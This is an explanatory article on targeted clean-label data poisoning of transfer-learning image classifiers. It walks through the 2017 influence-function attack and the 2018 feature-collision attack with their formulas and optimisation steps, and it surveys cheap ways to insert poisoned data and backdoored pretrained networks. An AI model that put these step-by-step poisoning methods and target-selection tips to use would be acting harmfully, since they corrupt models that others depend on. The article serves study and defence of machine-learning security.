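# Single poisoned image attacks on transfer learning

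## Transfer learning and the ways its training data can be poisoned

Transfer learning builds a model for a new task from a neural network already trained for another. In image classification, the older network has usually learned from a very large public collection of photographs, while the new task has a modest dataset, perhaps a few thousand labelled pictures. Reusing the network saves labelling and computing time, but it also makes the new model vulnerable to outsiders, because one picture in a small dataset can noticeably affect what the model learns. Data poisoning means manipulating training data to change how the finished model behaves. Since 2017, researchers have shown that, under certain conditions, one altered picture is enough to make a classifier misclassify another picture that the attacker chose in advance.

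### From a pretrained network to a dog-or-fish classifier

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that tells dogs from fish in order to attack it. They started with Inception v3, an image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's last layer produces one score for each ImageNet class. The rest of the network, called the feature extractor, turns any image into a list of 2,048 numbers, called its features. These numbers are the image's coordinates in feature space. Images with similar content tend to lie near one another there, so a new task needs little further training.

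On top of the extractor goes a new last layer, the classifier head. For two classes the head amounts to one weight per feature plus a constant. If f(x) stands for the features of image x, the head computes

s(x) = w · f(x) + b

and answers "dog" when the score is positive and "fish" when it is negative. The points with a score of zero form a flat boundary through feature space. Training the head means finding a w and b that put the dogs on one side of this boundary and the fish on the other. With 900 training images of each kind, the classifier got 99.5% of its test images right.

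That experiment trained only the head, an approach called frozen-feature training, or linear probing when the head is linear. End-to-end fine-tuning updates every layer, including the extractor. If the extractor stays frozen, an attacker with a copy of the public network can compute an image's exact position in feature space before the victim has trained anything. Under end-to-end fine-tuning, these positions change during training. *DinoDental* (2026), a benchmark on dental images, lists a third widely used option, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the pretrained weights fixed but still changes the features by training small modules added inside the network.

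Both main methods are in regular use in 2025 and 2026, though the available counts are rough. *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues, 2026) found 1,833 natural-science papers published through 2025 that reuse pretrained models. In 1,329 of them, the scientists adapted a model to a different task, but that count does not separate frozen extractors from fine-tuned ones. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025), a study of 401 open-source projects, classifies 59% of the pipelines it examined as mainly feature extraction, but the figure includes language and speech models, and some of these pipelines also fine-tune.

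Advice on whether to freeze or fine-tune a pretrained network depends on the task. According to the review *Exploring Deep Transfer Learning for Medical Image Processing and Analysis*, freezing the ImageNet layers and training only the classifier reduces overfitting when labelled images are scarce, while fine-tuning is better suited to segmentation (outlining a structure pixel by pixel). Better extractors have strengthened the case for freezing. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3* that one frozen network from Meta reached state-of-the-art results in object detection and segmentation, ahead of specialised fine-tuned systems. The gain from fine-tuning can also be small. *Now We Know?* (2026) found this for TerraMind, a model for satellite imagery, although on one task, mapping sea ice, the frozen version with a linear output layer did little better than chance. Frozen-feature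 training therefore seems best suited to datasets with few labelled images and a task similar to the original one, and a single image has the most influence in such datasets.

### Targeted poisoning, clean labels and triggers

Some poisoning attacks are meant to ruin a model altogether, and the owner can usually detect these by measuring accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes the model's prediction for a chosen, unmodified test image but leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal it.

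Suppose the attacker wants the dog-or-fish classifier to label one particular photograph of a fish as a dog. That photograph is the target image, and "dog" is the base class, the class the attacker wants the target to receive. (Some papers call this the target class.) The attacker slightly alters an ordinary picture of a dog, the base image, to make the poison image, which goes into the training set. The attack succeeds if the classifier trained on that set labels the target as a dog, and the attack success rate is the share of trials in which this happens.

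In a trigger backdoor, by contrast, the attacker picks a pattern, and the poisoned model misclassifies any input that carries it. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, give the example of an attacker who adds a yellow sticker to a small share of the training images and labels those images "parrot". The trained model then classifies a dog with a yellow sticker as a parrot. The attacker can cause many inputs to be misclassified, but has to get the sticker into each of them at test time. Shafahi and colleagues had in mind situations where this is impossible, such as a face-recognition system at a staffed security desk, or a spam filter that reads a competitor's email. Evasion attacks have the same limitation, because they alter the test image rather than the training data.

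A poison image is clean-label if its label is the one an honest human labeller would give it, even though the image itself has been altered. The term applies whatever the attack's goal, so trigger backdoors can be clean-label too. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples.

Shafahi and colleagues wrote that their target image gains a "backdoor" into the base class, although their attack uses no trigger. The poison image is labeled "dog" but lies close to the target, an image of a fish, in feature space. Training the head on the poison shifts the decision boundary so that the poison falls on the dog side. The target lies right beside the poison and is not in the training set to counteract this shift, so it ends up on the dog side too. This backdoor works for only that one image, and the attacker adds nothing to the image at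 test time. Later authors, including NIST, mostly reserve "backdoor" for attacks with a trigger.

When the extractor is frozen, the attack affects only the 2,048 weights and the constant in the classifier's head. The pretrained weights are identical before and after the victim trains on the poison, so other classifiers that use the same extractor are unaffected. The victim can remove the problem by discarding the head and training a new one without the poison image.

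### What the attacker must know and control

One of the three things the attacker needs in the basic version of the attack is the feature extractor, including its weights, to compute where the poison and the target lie in feature space. Researchers call this the white-box setting. Shafahi and colleagues considered it a reasonable assumption because people often use well-known networks such as Inception and ResNet as ready-made extractors. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) similarly notes that most transfer learning starts from standard public models, so an attacker unsure which one the victim uses could gather many of them and design the poison to work on all. In the black-box setting, the attacker does not know the victim's extractor and has to design the poison on substitute networks, hoping that the victim's features are similar.

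The attacker must also have the target image before the victim trains the classifier, since the poison has to match the target's features. This is easy if the target is a file already in circulation and harder if it is a photo that has not been taken yet.

Finally, the poison must enter the training set and receive the base-class label. The attacker does not need to see the other training images, assign any labels or touch the training code. According to Shafahi and colleagues, an earlier targeted attack by Suciu and colleagues in 2018 needed poisons to fill at least 12.5% of every minibatch, the small group of images that a network processes at each training step. By comparison, one poison among the 1,801 images in the dog-or-fish dataset is less than 0.06% of the total.

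### Why a mislabelled copy is too easy

An attacker who could also choose the labels could simply add the target fish image to the training set with the label "dog". Training pushes the head to give this image a positive score. The frozen extractor produces the same features for the image at test time, so the head gives it the same positive score. The attack can fail only if the head does not fit the false label. In the dog-or-fish case, the head has 2,048 weights to adjust and 1,801 images to fit, and Shafahi and colleagues point out that a system with more unknowns than equations lets the head fit every training label, provided that no image appears twice. According to NIST, researchers mostly study targeted poisoning under the clean-label condition because attacks with false labels are easy.

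That condition rules out the copy, because a person checking the dataset would see a fish marked "dog" and delete it or correct the label. The poison now has to look like a dog to a person while its features match those of one particular fish. These requirements conflict, because the extractor is useful for this task due to its placing dogs and fish in different regions of feature space. The attacker must find a change to the pixels that is too small to notice yet moves the image a long way in feature space. The features must also match closely. If the features of the poison and the target differ by a vector d, their scores differ by w · d, and the head classifies the target as a dog only if this difference is smaller than the margin by which it places the poison on the dog side of the boundary.

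Feature collision means altering a base image until its features nearly match those of the target. Shafahi and colleagues used it to fool the frozen dog-or-fish classifier in all 1,099 of their trials.

### How an image gets into a dataset

Goldblum and colleagues distinguish passive from active ways of getting a poisoned image into training data. A passive attacker leaves the image on a website and waits for a program that collects training data to find it. An active attacker submits it directly, for instance as a photograph in a user profile. To poison a spam filter's training data, an attacker could email people inside the organisation. NIST notes that malware detection is a natural clean-label setting because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus software, which the attacker does not control, then labels it.

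Researchers had long mostly assumed that an attacker could get poisoned data into a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether this was feasible. Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain name expires, anyone who buys it can change what its addresses return. The paper calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million or so captioned images. Some smaller datasets were more exposed. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, or about 600 of its roughly 100,000 face photographs labelled by identity. FaceScrub publishes checksums that would reveal a changed file, but nearly all the third-party download tools ignored them.

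The buyer of a domain controls the image but not its caption. An attacker may be able to work around this, because nobody necessarily looks at the new image. They could pick an address whose caption already contains "dog" and serve the target fish image from it, which is the trivial attack of adding a mislabelled copy of the target. The clean-label condition matters when a person or an independent process checks or assigns the label after the image arrives. That is plausible for a dataset of 1,800 images but not feasible for one of 400 million.

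Carlini and colleagues also simulated the attack's effects on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images and trained a model from scratch, and in 60% of cases it gave the chosen picture the class they wanted. Because this experiment used many poisons in a huge pretraining set, it does not show what one image can do in a small one. The domain study does show that outsiders can get pictures into training data cheaply, but whether they can get a specific picture into a particular victim's modest dataset depends on how that victim collects images. The team looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none. Even so, joint guidance from US security agencies in May 2025 includes web-crawled images and expired domains among the risks to the data supply chain, according to the summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and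 Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

### When the downloaded network is itself malicious

Other attacks corrupt the pretrained network before the victim downloads it. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger backdoor that stays inactive until the victim adapts the network by prompt learning, which keeps the network frozen and learns a border of pixels to add around every input. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the adapted network assigned the attacker's class to 98.66% of the pictures with the trigger. In *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), the backdoor becomes active when the victim fine-tunes the whole network on entirely clean data, with success rates of up to 97%. Both attacks require the attacker to supply the weights and place a trigger in the test image, but neither requires access to the victim's training data. These assumptions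 are almost the reverse of those behind a single poisoned image. The precautions also differ, since inspecting the new dataset cannot reveal a fault in the downloaded network. Only 47 of the 401 projects in *Software Dependencies 2.0* specified which version of a pretrained model they load. BadBone remains a laboratory demonstration, and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports no record of its use against deployed systems.

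## The 2017 influence-function attack: changing one of 1,800 training images

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) fooled a dog-or-fish classifier by altering a picture already in its training set, a year before Shafahi and colleagues attacked a classifier built for the same task. Koh and Liang mainly wanted to explain predictions by tracing them back to the training examples responsible. For this they used the influence function, a technique from robust statistics, which studies how far unusual data points can distort a result. The same mathematics can be used to edit a training image so that the classifier gets a chosen test image wrong.

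To the authors' knowledge, this was the first demonstration that visually undetectable changes to training images could mislead an otherwise accurate neural network. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues had used a mathematically equivalent method against a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, but they had to make obvious changes to images of handwritten digits.

### From a training pixel to a test prediction

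Training the classifier head finds the weights w that minimise the average loss over the n training images. The loss L is small when the classifier confidently gives an image its correct label and large when it confidently gives the wrong one. An influence function measures how fast the trained weights would change if one training example counted for slightly more in that average. Removing an example reduces its share from 1/n to zero, so the function can also estimate the effect of removal without retraining.

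The attack uses a version of this calculation for an example that changes but stays in the dataset. Suppose the attacker adds δ, a list of small changes to the pixel values, to a training image z. If the head is then retrained, the loss on the target image t changes by approximately

ΔL(t) ≈ −(1/n) · ∇_w L(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇_x∇_w L(z) · δ

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇_w L(z) describes how image z pulls on the weights during training. The mixed derivative ∇_x∇_w L(z) describes how that pull changes with each pixel value. Calculating it requires differentiating through all of Inception v3, even though its weights are frozen, because the pixels affect the head only through that network.

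The next factor, H⁻¹, converts a change in pull into a movement of the weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes the loss's curvature, or how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The same pull moves the weights much further in a direction where the loss is nearly flat than in one where moving them would sharply raise the loss on the other training images. If the curvature is a hundredth as large, the movement is a hundred times as large.

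Finally, the test gradient ∇_w L(t) converts the weight change into a change in the loss on the target. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient. Multiplying everything to the left of δ gives one number for each pixel value in the training image. A positive number means increasing that pixel value should raise the target's loss.

### Step, project, retrain

Koh and Liang began with an unaltered training image and ran each attack for 100 rounds. In each round, they calculated the influence of every pixel value on the target's loss and moved each value by 0.02, up or down according to the sign of its influence. They then projected the result back onto the set of images with the same 8-bit representation as the original, retrained the head, and began the next round from the new weights.

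The projection lets each colour value move by at most half a unit. Ordinary image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so rounding restores the original picture. A copy of the code for one of these attacks, on notebook.community, gives the largest change as 0.5 of a unit. The code represents pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, where half a unit is about 0.004. If the main experiment used the same scale, a step of 0.02 would move every value to one end of its permitted range, and later rounds would only switch some values to the other end.

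Because of this limit, saving the altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the alteration, so the attack as tested requires a dataset that stores images at higher precision. A change of one or two whole units would survive saving and still be very hard to see, but the published success rates are for the smaller change.

### One, two and ten altered images

As in the 2018 attack, the victim was a head trained on the frozen Inception v3 features of 900 dogs and 900 fish. Before any attack it classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang took each of the 591 as a separate target, with a fresh copy of the training set, and looked for a change to one training image that would reverse the prediction. They found one for 335 targets, or 57%. With two altered images per target they reversed 77% of the predictions, and with ten they reversed all but one. (Feature collision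 later succeeded every time with one.)

The method raises the loss on the target but does not specify which wrong label the classifier should give. With two classes this makes no difference, since a misclassified dog can only be labelled a fish. With more classes, an attacker who wanted a particular label would need to change the objective to favour it.

In another experiment, the attackers altered one training image to maximise the average loss over 30 photographs of the first author's dog, in various poses and against various backgrounds. This caused the classifier to label 16 of the 30 as fish. The attackers used all 30 photographs to calculate the alteration, so the experiment does not show whether it would also work on new photographs of the same dog.

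The code on notebook.community shows that the altered image was labeled "fish" and that, before the attack, the head classified all 1,800 training images and all 30 dog photographs correctly. After retraining, it misclassified only one of the training images, the altered one, to which it gave a 33% probability of being a fish. Feature collision relies on the head learning the poison's label, but here the head never fitted the poison, because weight decay penalized the large weights needed to do so. Training on the poison still moved the weights far enough that the head misclassified more than half of the dog photographs.

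### Why such a small change is enough

One of Koh and Liang's three observations about their successful attacks was that the altered images moved much further in feature space than in pixel space, relative to the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. They moved by less than 1% of that distance in pixel space, but by about the full distance in the feature space of Inception v3. For the image used against the 30 dog photographs, the code on notebook.community gives a feature-space movement of 11.1, compared with an average distance of 12.9 between a fish image and the centre of the fish class. A defender who compared features might therefore detect a change that a person looking at the picture could not see.

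According to Koh and Liang, the attack shifts the training image in a direction in which the data vary little, and the head overfits along it. The inverse Hessian explains why this works. For a logistic head, which turns the score into a probability, the Hessian is a weighted measure of how the training features vary. If the training images hardly differ along some direction, they do little to determine the head's weight there, so moving one image along it can change the weight considerably. If the target also has a component in this direction, its score changes too.

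Such directions must exist because the 1,800 training images span at most 1,800 of the feature space's 2,048 dimensions. No training image has any component in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 248, so only weight decay penalizes changes to the model's weights there.

The measurements for the 30-photograph attack fit this explanation. The altered image moved 11.1 units, but its distance from the centre of the dog class fell only from 11.6 to 11.3, and its distance from the centre of the fish class rose from 13.0 to 14.0, so most of the movement was neither towards the dogs nor away from the fish. This attack does not require the poison to resemble the target in feature space. In a related analysis of the same network, Koh and Liang found that some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were images of dogs with very different features.

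Koh and Liang expected larger training sets to be harder to attack. More images would leave fewer directions in which the training data vary little, and the factor 1/n in the formula gives each image less weight. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the number of images.

They also observed that ambiguous or mislabelled training images make the best poisons. The image used against the 30 photographs shows both a dog and a fish. The original classifier had 77% confidence in its correct label, the lowest for any training image, and the next lowest was 90%. For a logistic head, every term of the mixed derivative includes the classifier's probability for the wrong label as a factor. That probability is 0.23 for the ambiguous image and 0.001 for an image classified with 99.9% confidence. Other things being equal, the same change in features therefore has about 230 times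 as much effect when made to the ambiguous image. This gives an attacker who can choose which image to alter a considerable advantage over one who controls only a typical image.

### What the attacker needs

This attack requires more knowledge and access than the basic version of feature collision. Besides the extractor and the target image, the attacker needs the victim's other training data, because the Hessian and the trained weights depend on all 1,800 images. The attacker must also be able to replace an image in the set, or contribute one and predict the rest of the set. Repeated retraining is a smaller obstacle because the head has only 2,048 weights. Retraining a whole network 100 times for each target would take far more computation.

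The derivation also assumes that the trained weights minimise the loss and that the loss is strictly convex, so it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. A logistic head with weight decay on frozen features meets this condition, but a deep network trained end to end does not, and its Hessian may not have a usable inverse. Koh and Liang checked their estimates on a very small convolutional network, with 2,616 weights, after adding a correction to make the Hessian invertible. The predicted effects of removing training examples correlated well with the actual effects (0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). However, the image attack itself used only a frozen extractor.

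### Later tests of influence estimates

More recent research gives reason to distrust influence functions, even for linear heads. Koh and Liang had found a close match between predicted and actual effects for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, but it had 55,000 training images and only 7,840 weights, whereas the dog-or-fish head has more weights than images. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) tested the estimates on the dog-or-fish task by removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training images and refitting the head. Influence functions typically underestimated the effect and became accurate only under strong regularisation (a heavy penalty on large weights). This is because the standard formula uses a Hessian that still includes the removed images, so it overstates how strongly the remaining data constrain the weights. Correcting for each image's own contribution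 made the estimates much more accurate.

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) derives error bounds for convex losses and names last-layer training as a direct application. Its sharpest result compares influence functions with a Newton step, a more compute-intensive estimate that recalculates the Hessian after the removal. For logistic regression on idealised random features, the Newton step is closer to the result of actual retraining when there are many more features than removed examples. The theorem assumes far fewer features than the square root of the number of training examples, which is about 42 for 1,800 images. The guarantee therefore does not cover a head with 2,048 features, although Rubinstein and Hopkins expect the pattern to continue outside the range they analysed.

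The 57% result holds despite these findings. The studies concern removing images, whereas the attack depends on the direction in which each pixel is changed. For a convex loss and a fully trained head, the formula gives the exact slope of the target's loss at the current image, and errors arise only as the change grows. Koh and Liang recalculated the slope after every retraining and used only its signs. The reversed predictions also came from retrained classifiers rather than estimates. The newer findings matter more for Koh and Liang's suggestion that developers could use the size of these influences to measure a model's vulnerability, because an underestimate would make the model look safer than it is.

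The direction itself is less reliable in deep networks. Experiments in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that estimates were fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Training is also random, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) that this makes it hard to tell whether a change in one run came from the altered data or from chance. The problem does not arise for a convex head trained to its minimum, because it has a single solution. The paper also shows that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate changes in the distribution of trained models even when the loss is not convex. This gives the method some theoretical support in deep learning, but for averages over many runs.

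In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) extended the 2017 attack to a small residual network, using an approximate Hessian and altering 100 of 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10. They resumed training from a late checkpoint for one pass through the data. The share of trials in which the network gave the test image the class they had chosen rose from 10% to 37%. It started at 10% because they paired each test image with all ten classes, including the one the network already predicted. The edits were considerably more effective than replacing one influential training image with a mislabelled copy of the test image.

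## The 2018 feature-collision attack: adding one image to the training set

Koh and Liang had to know the whole training set to edit one picture in it. A year later, Shafahi and colleagues published an attack that adds a new picture instead of editing an existing one. The attacker makes this picture without using the victim model's head, and so doesn't need to invert a Hessian or retrain anything between rounds.

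### What the attacker minimises

The poison image p is the solution of an optimisation problem:

p = argmin_x ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

"Argmin" means the image x that makes the expression as small as possible. As before, f(x) is the list of 2,048 features that the frozen extractor computes for x, and t is the target image. Here b is the base image, rather than the constant in the head's score.

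The first term is the squared distance between x and the target in feature space. To compute it, the attacker takes the difference between the two images on each of the 2,048 features, squares it and adds up the squares. The second term is the squared distance between x and the base image, computed the same way from pixel values. In the dog-or-fish case, when both terms are small, the picture has nearly the same features as the chosen fish and nearly the same pixels as the original dog.

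The coefficient β controls how strongly changes to the dog image's pixels are penalised. At β = 0 the best solution is the target image itself, which a labeller would correctly mark as a fish, while at a very large β it is the unaltered dog. The useful values lie in between, and the attacker has to find one by tuning, as Lin, Dang and colleagues (2021) point out in *ML Attack Models*.

ImageNet photographs come in different sizes, so Shafahi and colleagues set β = 0.25 × 2,048² / dim², where dim is the dimension of the base image. If dim counts colour values, a picture of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 of them, and β is about 0.000014. Doubling the width and height cuts β to a sixteenth but only quadruples the number of squared differences in the sum, so the penalty for changing every value by the same small amount falls to a quarter. The attacker also has more values to adjust in a larger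 picture. Both effects fit what Shafahi and colleagues observed, that the attack works from any base image but takes fewer rounds when the base has a higher resolution.

The objective closely resembles an older method for making adversarial examples, which are test images altered slightly so that a trained classifier mislabels them. Lin and colleagues describe how Szegedy and colleagues made such images by minimising the size of the pixel change plus a loss for the desired wrong class. Feature collision replaces that loss with the distance to the target's features. The poison is itself an adversarial example, because a head trained on clean data would be expected to label this picture of a dog as a fish, but the attacker gives it to the victim as training data instead of using it at test time.

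### One forward step and one backward step

The algorithm begins with the unaltered base image, x₀ = b, and repeats two steps up to 1,000 times. The forward step ignores the base image and moves the pixels so as to bring the features closer to the target's:

x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(t)‖²

The gradient ∇ gives, for every colour value in the image, how fast the squared feature distance would grow if that value increased. To calculate it, the attacker passes the image through the extractor and then works backwards through every layer, which requires the extractor's weights. The learning rate λ sets the length of the step.

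The backward step ignores the features and pulls the result part of the way back towards the base image:

x_new = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

This is a weighted average of the moved image and the base. (Strictly, it minimises the objective with β/2 in place of β, but this makes no practical difference to an attacker who tunes β by trial.) Handling the pixel and feature terms separately is called forward-backward splitting. It is convenient because the pixel term can be solved exactly in each round, and only the feature term has to go through the network.

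A made-up example with one pixel and one feature shows how the steps interact. Let the feature be half the pixel value. The base pixel is 100, so its feature is 50, and the target's feature is 60. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.625, the forward step moves the pixel from 100 to 104. The backward step then takes a weighted average of 104 and 100, which gives 103.2. Later rounds raise the pixel further, but the forward push weakens as the feature approaches 60, and the backward pull strengthens as the pixel moves away from 100. They balance when the pixel is about 108.9 and the feature about 54.4. The features never match exactly as long as the objective penalizes pixel changes.

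The attack works far better on a real image than in this example because a real image has so many pixels. In the example, closing the gap would take a change of 20 units in the single pixel. If 100 pixels each influenced the feature as strongly, a change of 0.2 units in each would be enough. A photograph has hundreds of thousands of colour values and the extractor produces only 2,048 features, so the attacker can move the image a long way in feature space by making many changes too small to see. The extractor is also highly nonlinear, which Shafahi and colleagues give as the reason collisions exist.

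The algorithm stopped early if the poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space. This threshold was chosen because it was about the smallest distance between any two training images. An attacker who has not seen the training set could not calculate it, but could run the algorithm until the distance between the poison and the target stops falling.

### A hard limit on each pixel

The penalty β‖x − b‖² restrains the total change and allows a few pixels to change a lot if the others hardly move. In a second version, Shafahi and colleagues dropped the penalty and set a limit for each colour value instead:

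p = argmin_x ‖f(x) − f(t)‖², with every value within 2 units (out of 255) of the base image

The forward step stays the same, but clipping replaces the backward step. If a base value is 100 and the forward step moves it to 104, the algorithm resets it to 102, but it leaves a value of 101.3 unchanged. There is no β to tune, and the attack kept its 100% success rate.

They chose the figure of 2 to match Koh and Liang's experiments, although the projection in those experiments allows movement of only half a unit. The larger changes can survive being saved in an ordinary 8-bit file, but rounding would still shift fractional values slightly and so change the features. A careful attacker would therefore measure the feature distance again on the saved file.

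### Why the head accepts the poison's label

The attack succeeds if the head learns to classify the poison as a dog and the target falls on the same side of the decision boundary as the poison. The head's capacity largely determines whether it learns the poison's label.

The head gives an image x the score s(x) = w · f(x) + c, where a positive score means the base class. Requiring a particular score on each of the 1,801 training images gives 1,801 linear equations in 2,048 unknown weights. If no image's features are a weighted sum of the features of the others, these equations have a solution for any set of scores. In that case, the head can label every clean image correctly and also label an image with the features of a fish as "dog".

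Shafahi and colleagues require only that there be no duplicate images, which does not strictly guarantee that a linear head can fit the poison along with every other image. If the poison's features lay exactly halfway between those of two training fish, the head would give the poison the average of their scores, so it could not label both of them as fish and the poison as a dog, even though all three images are different. Such a coincidence is very unlikely when there are fewer images than feature dimensions. The problem becomes a real obstacle when images greatly outnumber dimensions, because training fish may then surround the poison, and the head could fit it only by misclassifying some of them.

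Training should find suitable weights, because the loss of a linear head is convex and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. In the experiments, the training loss fell below 0.00001 after 100 passes through the data, and the heads classified every training image correctly, including the poison. Even if the poison had accounted for all of the remaining loss, the head would have given it a probability above 98% of belonging to the base class, which corresponds to a score of about 4 or more.

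The head is guaranteed to fit the poison if there are fewer training examples than weights, the examples' features are linearly independent, and training continues until the loss is close to zero. Strong weight decay removes this guarantee, as it did in the 2017 attack on photographs of one dog.

### Why the target usually follows

Training does not directly fix the target's score, because the target is not in the training set. What constrains it is its closeness to the poison. Let m be the poison's score after training and δ the distance between poison and target in feature space. The constant c cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, which leaves

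s(t) = m + w · (f(t) − f(p))

The product of two vectors can never be lower than minus the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

s(t) ≥ m − ‖w‖δ

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. If the right-hand side is positive, the head must give the target the base class.

Suppose, for example, that ‖w‖ = 2 and m = 3. If δ = 1, the target's score is at least 3 − 2 = 1, so the attack is certain to succeed. If δ = 2, the bound is 3 − 4 = −1, and the target's score could be anywhere from −1 to 7, so success is probable but not certain. Success is guaranteed when δ is less than m/‖w‖ = 1.5, which is the poison's distance from the decision boundary. A target closer to the poison than that must be on the same side of the boundary.

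Longer training improves these odds only if it changes the direction or position of the boundary. Making the head more confident is not enough. If all the weights double, m rises to 6 and ‖w‖ to 4, so the dividing line stays at 1.5. The boundary's distance from the poison is also limited, because the boundary must pass between the poison and the nearest training fish to keep that fish on the fish side. The guarantee can therefore hold only if the target is closer to the poison than any fish in the training set is.

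The attacker can measure δ in advance but does not know m or ‖w‖, which depend on training data that only the victim has. This half of the argument is therefore probabilistic, and even a poison that meets the stopping rule of 3 units is not guaranteed to work. With a score of 4 and a distance of 3, for example, the bound ensures success only if ‖w‖ is below about 1.33.

The bound, however, describes the worst case, in which the small gap between poison and target points exactly against the weight vector. If the gap pointed in a random direction among 2,048 dimensions, its typical effect on the score would be about 45 times smaller. In the example with δ = 2, the target would then score close to 2.9. The real gap is probably somewhat worse for the attacker than a random one. The poison started among the dogs and moved towards the fish, so the remaining gap may point partly from dog to fish,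 the direction in which the score falls.

Shafahi and colleagues compare the process to adversarial training, a defence that trains a network on correctly labelled adversarial examples. A head trained on the poison becomes better at recognising dogs altered to resemble this particular fish, and as a side effect it misclassifies the real fish.

### 1,099 targets, one at a time

Before attacking the dog-or-fish classifier, Shafahi and colleagues removed every test image that also appeared in the training set, because the attack would be trivial if the same image could serve as both base and target. This left 698 dogs and 401 fish, and they used each of the 1,099 in turn as the target. For each target, they selected a base image of the other class from the test set, made a poison image, added it to the 1,800 clean images and trained a new head from random starting weights.

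All 1,099 attacks succeeded, compared with 57% for Koh and Liang, who worked under a tighter pixel limit. At 99.5% accuracy, the clean classifier would already have misclassified five or six of the targets, too few to affect the result much. The poisoned heads assigned the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%, equivalent to a score of about 5.5, so the typical target ended up well beyond the boundary.

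Test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 at worst. On average, the model misclassified about two more of the 1,099 test pictures, one of which may be the target.

The poison images had no visible sign of their purpose. One demonstration used a single photograph of a dog to make five poison images, each aimed at a different fish. All five looked the same as the original and as one another, so a reviewer who suspected one of them could not have told by eye which fish it was meant to affect.

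Shafahi and colleagues measured the angle between the weight vectors of the clean and poisoned classifiers and found that the poison had rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. Most of the rotation happened during the first pass through the training data, so they suggested that the attack might succeed even if the victim trained the head poorly.

The poisoned head was rotated 23 degrees from the clean one but classified only two fewer test pictures correctly. This is probably because the training images hardly vary along some directions, the same ones that the 2017 attack exploited. The head can change its weights along those directions to fit the poison without much effect on its scores for ordinary dogs and fish. The angle may also overstate the poison's influence. Many different heads fit the same 1,801 images, so if the clean and poisoned heads started from different random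 weights, they would have differed somewhat even without a poison. Measuring the angle between two clean heads trained from different random weights would show how much.

### A third class, and a warning about the 100%

In a further test, Shafahi and colleagues added 900 cat images, bringing the clean training set to 2,700. They attacked 100 randomly chosen targets with one poison each, and every attack succeeded. The three-way classifier was right on 96.4% of clean test images. With only 100 trials, the results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

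The 2018 paper argues that extra classes can even help the attacker, because they add weights and overfitting should occur as long as the examples do not outnumber the weights. A head with C classes has 2,048 × C weights, so three classes give 6,144 weights for 2,701 examples. But adding the same vector to the weights of all three classes changes no prediction, so there are effectively only 4,096 weights. Each image imposes two conditions, because its own class must outscore both of the others, which makes 5,402 conditions. The 2,701 feature vectors also cannot be linearly independent in 2,048 dimensions. The guarantee that holds for dogs and fish therefore does not extend to the three-class test.

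The heads still fitted all their training images, including the poisons. This makes the three-class result more informative than the paper's argument suggests, since it shows the attack working somewhat outside the range where the head is mathematically guaranteed to fit the poison. It is unclear how far outside that range the attack would keep working, because the 2,700 training images outnumber the features by only about a third, and photographs of cats, dogs and fish are easy to separate.

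Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning, and attribute theirs to the model having more weights than training examples. Lin and colleagues also attribute it to the victim model overfitting on the poison. Overfitting explains why the model gives the poison its assigned label, but the target's features must also be close enough to the poison's for it to get the same label, which depends on the extractor and the images. All 1,099 trials used the same extractor, pair of classes and 1,800 clean images, so they are very strong evidence that the attack works on that classifier but much weaker evidence that it works on others.

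An attacker can make success more likely by choosing the target carefully. The supplement to the 2018 paper recommends outliers, which are far from the other images of their class, and images close to the decision boundary. The boundary can move near an outlier without affecting many training images, and it only has to move slightly to change the classification of a target close to it.

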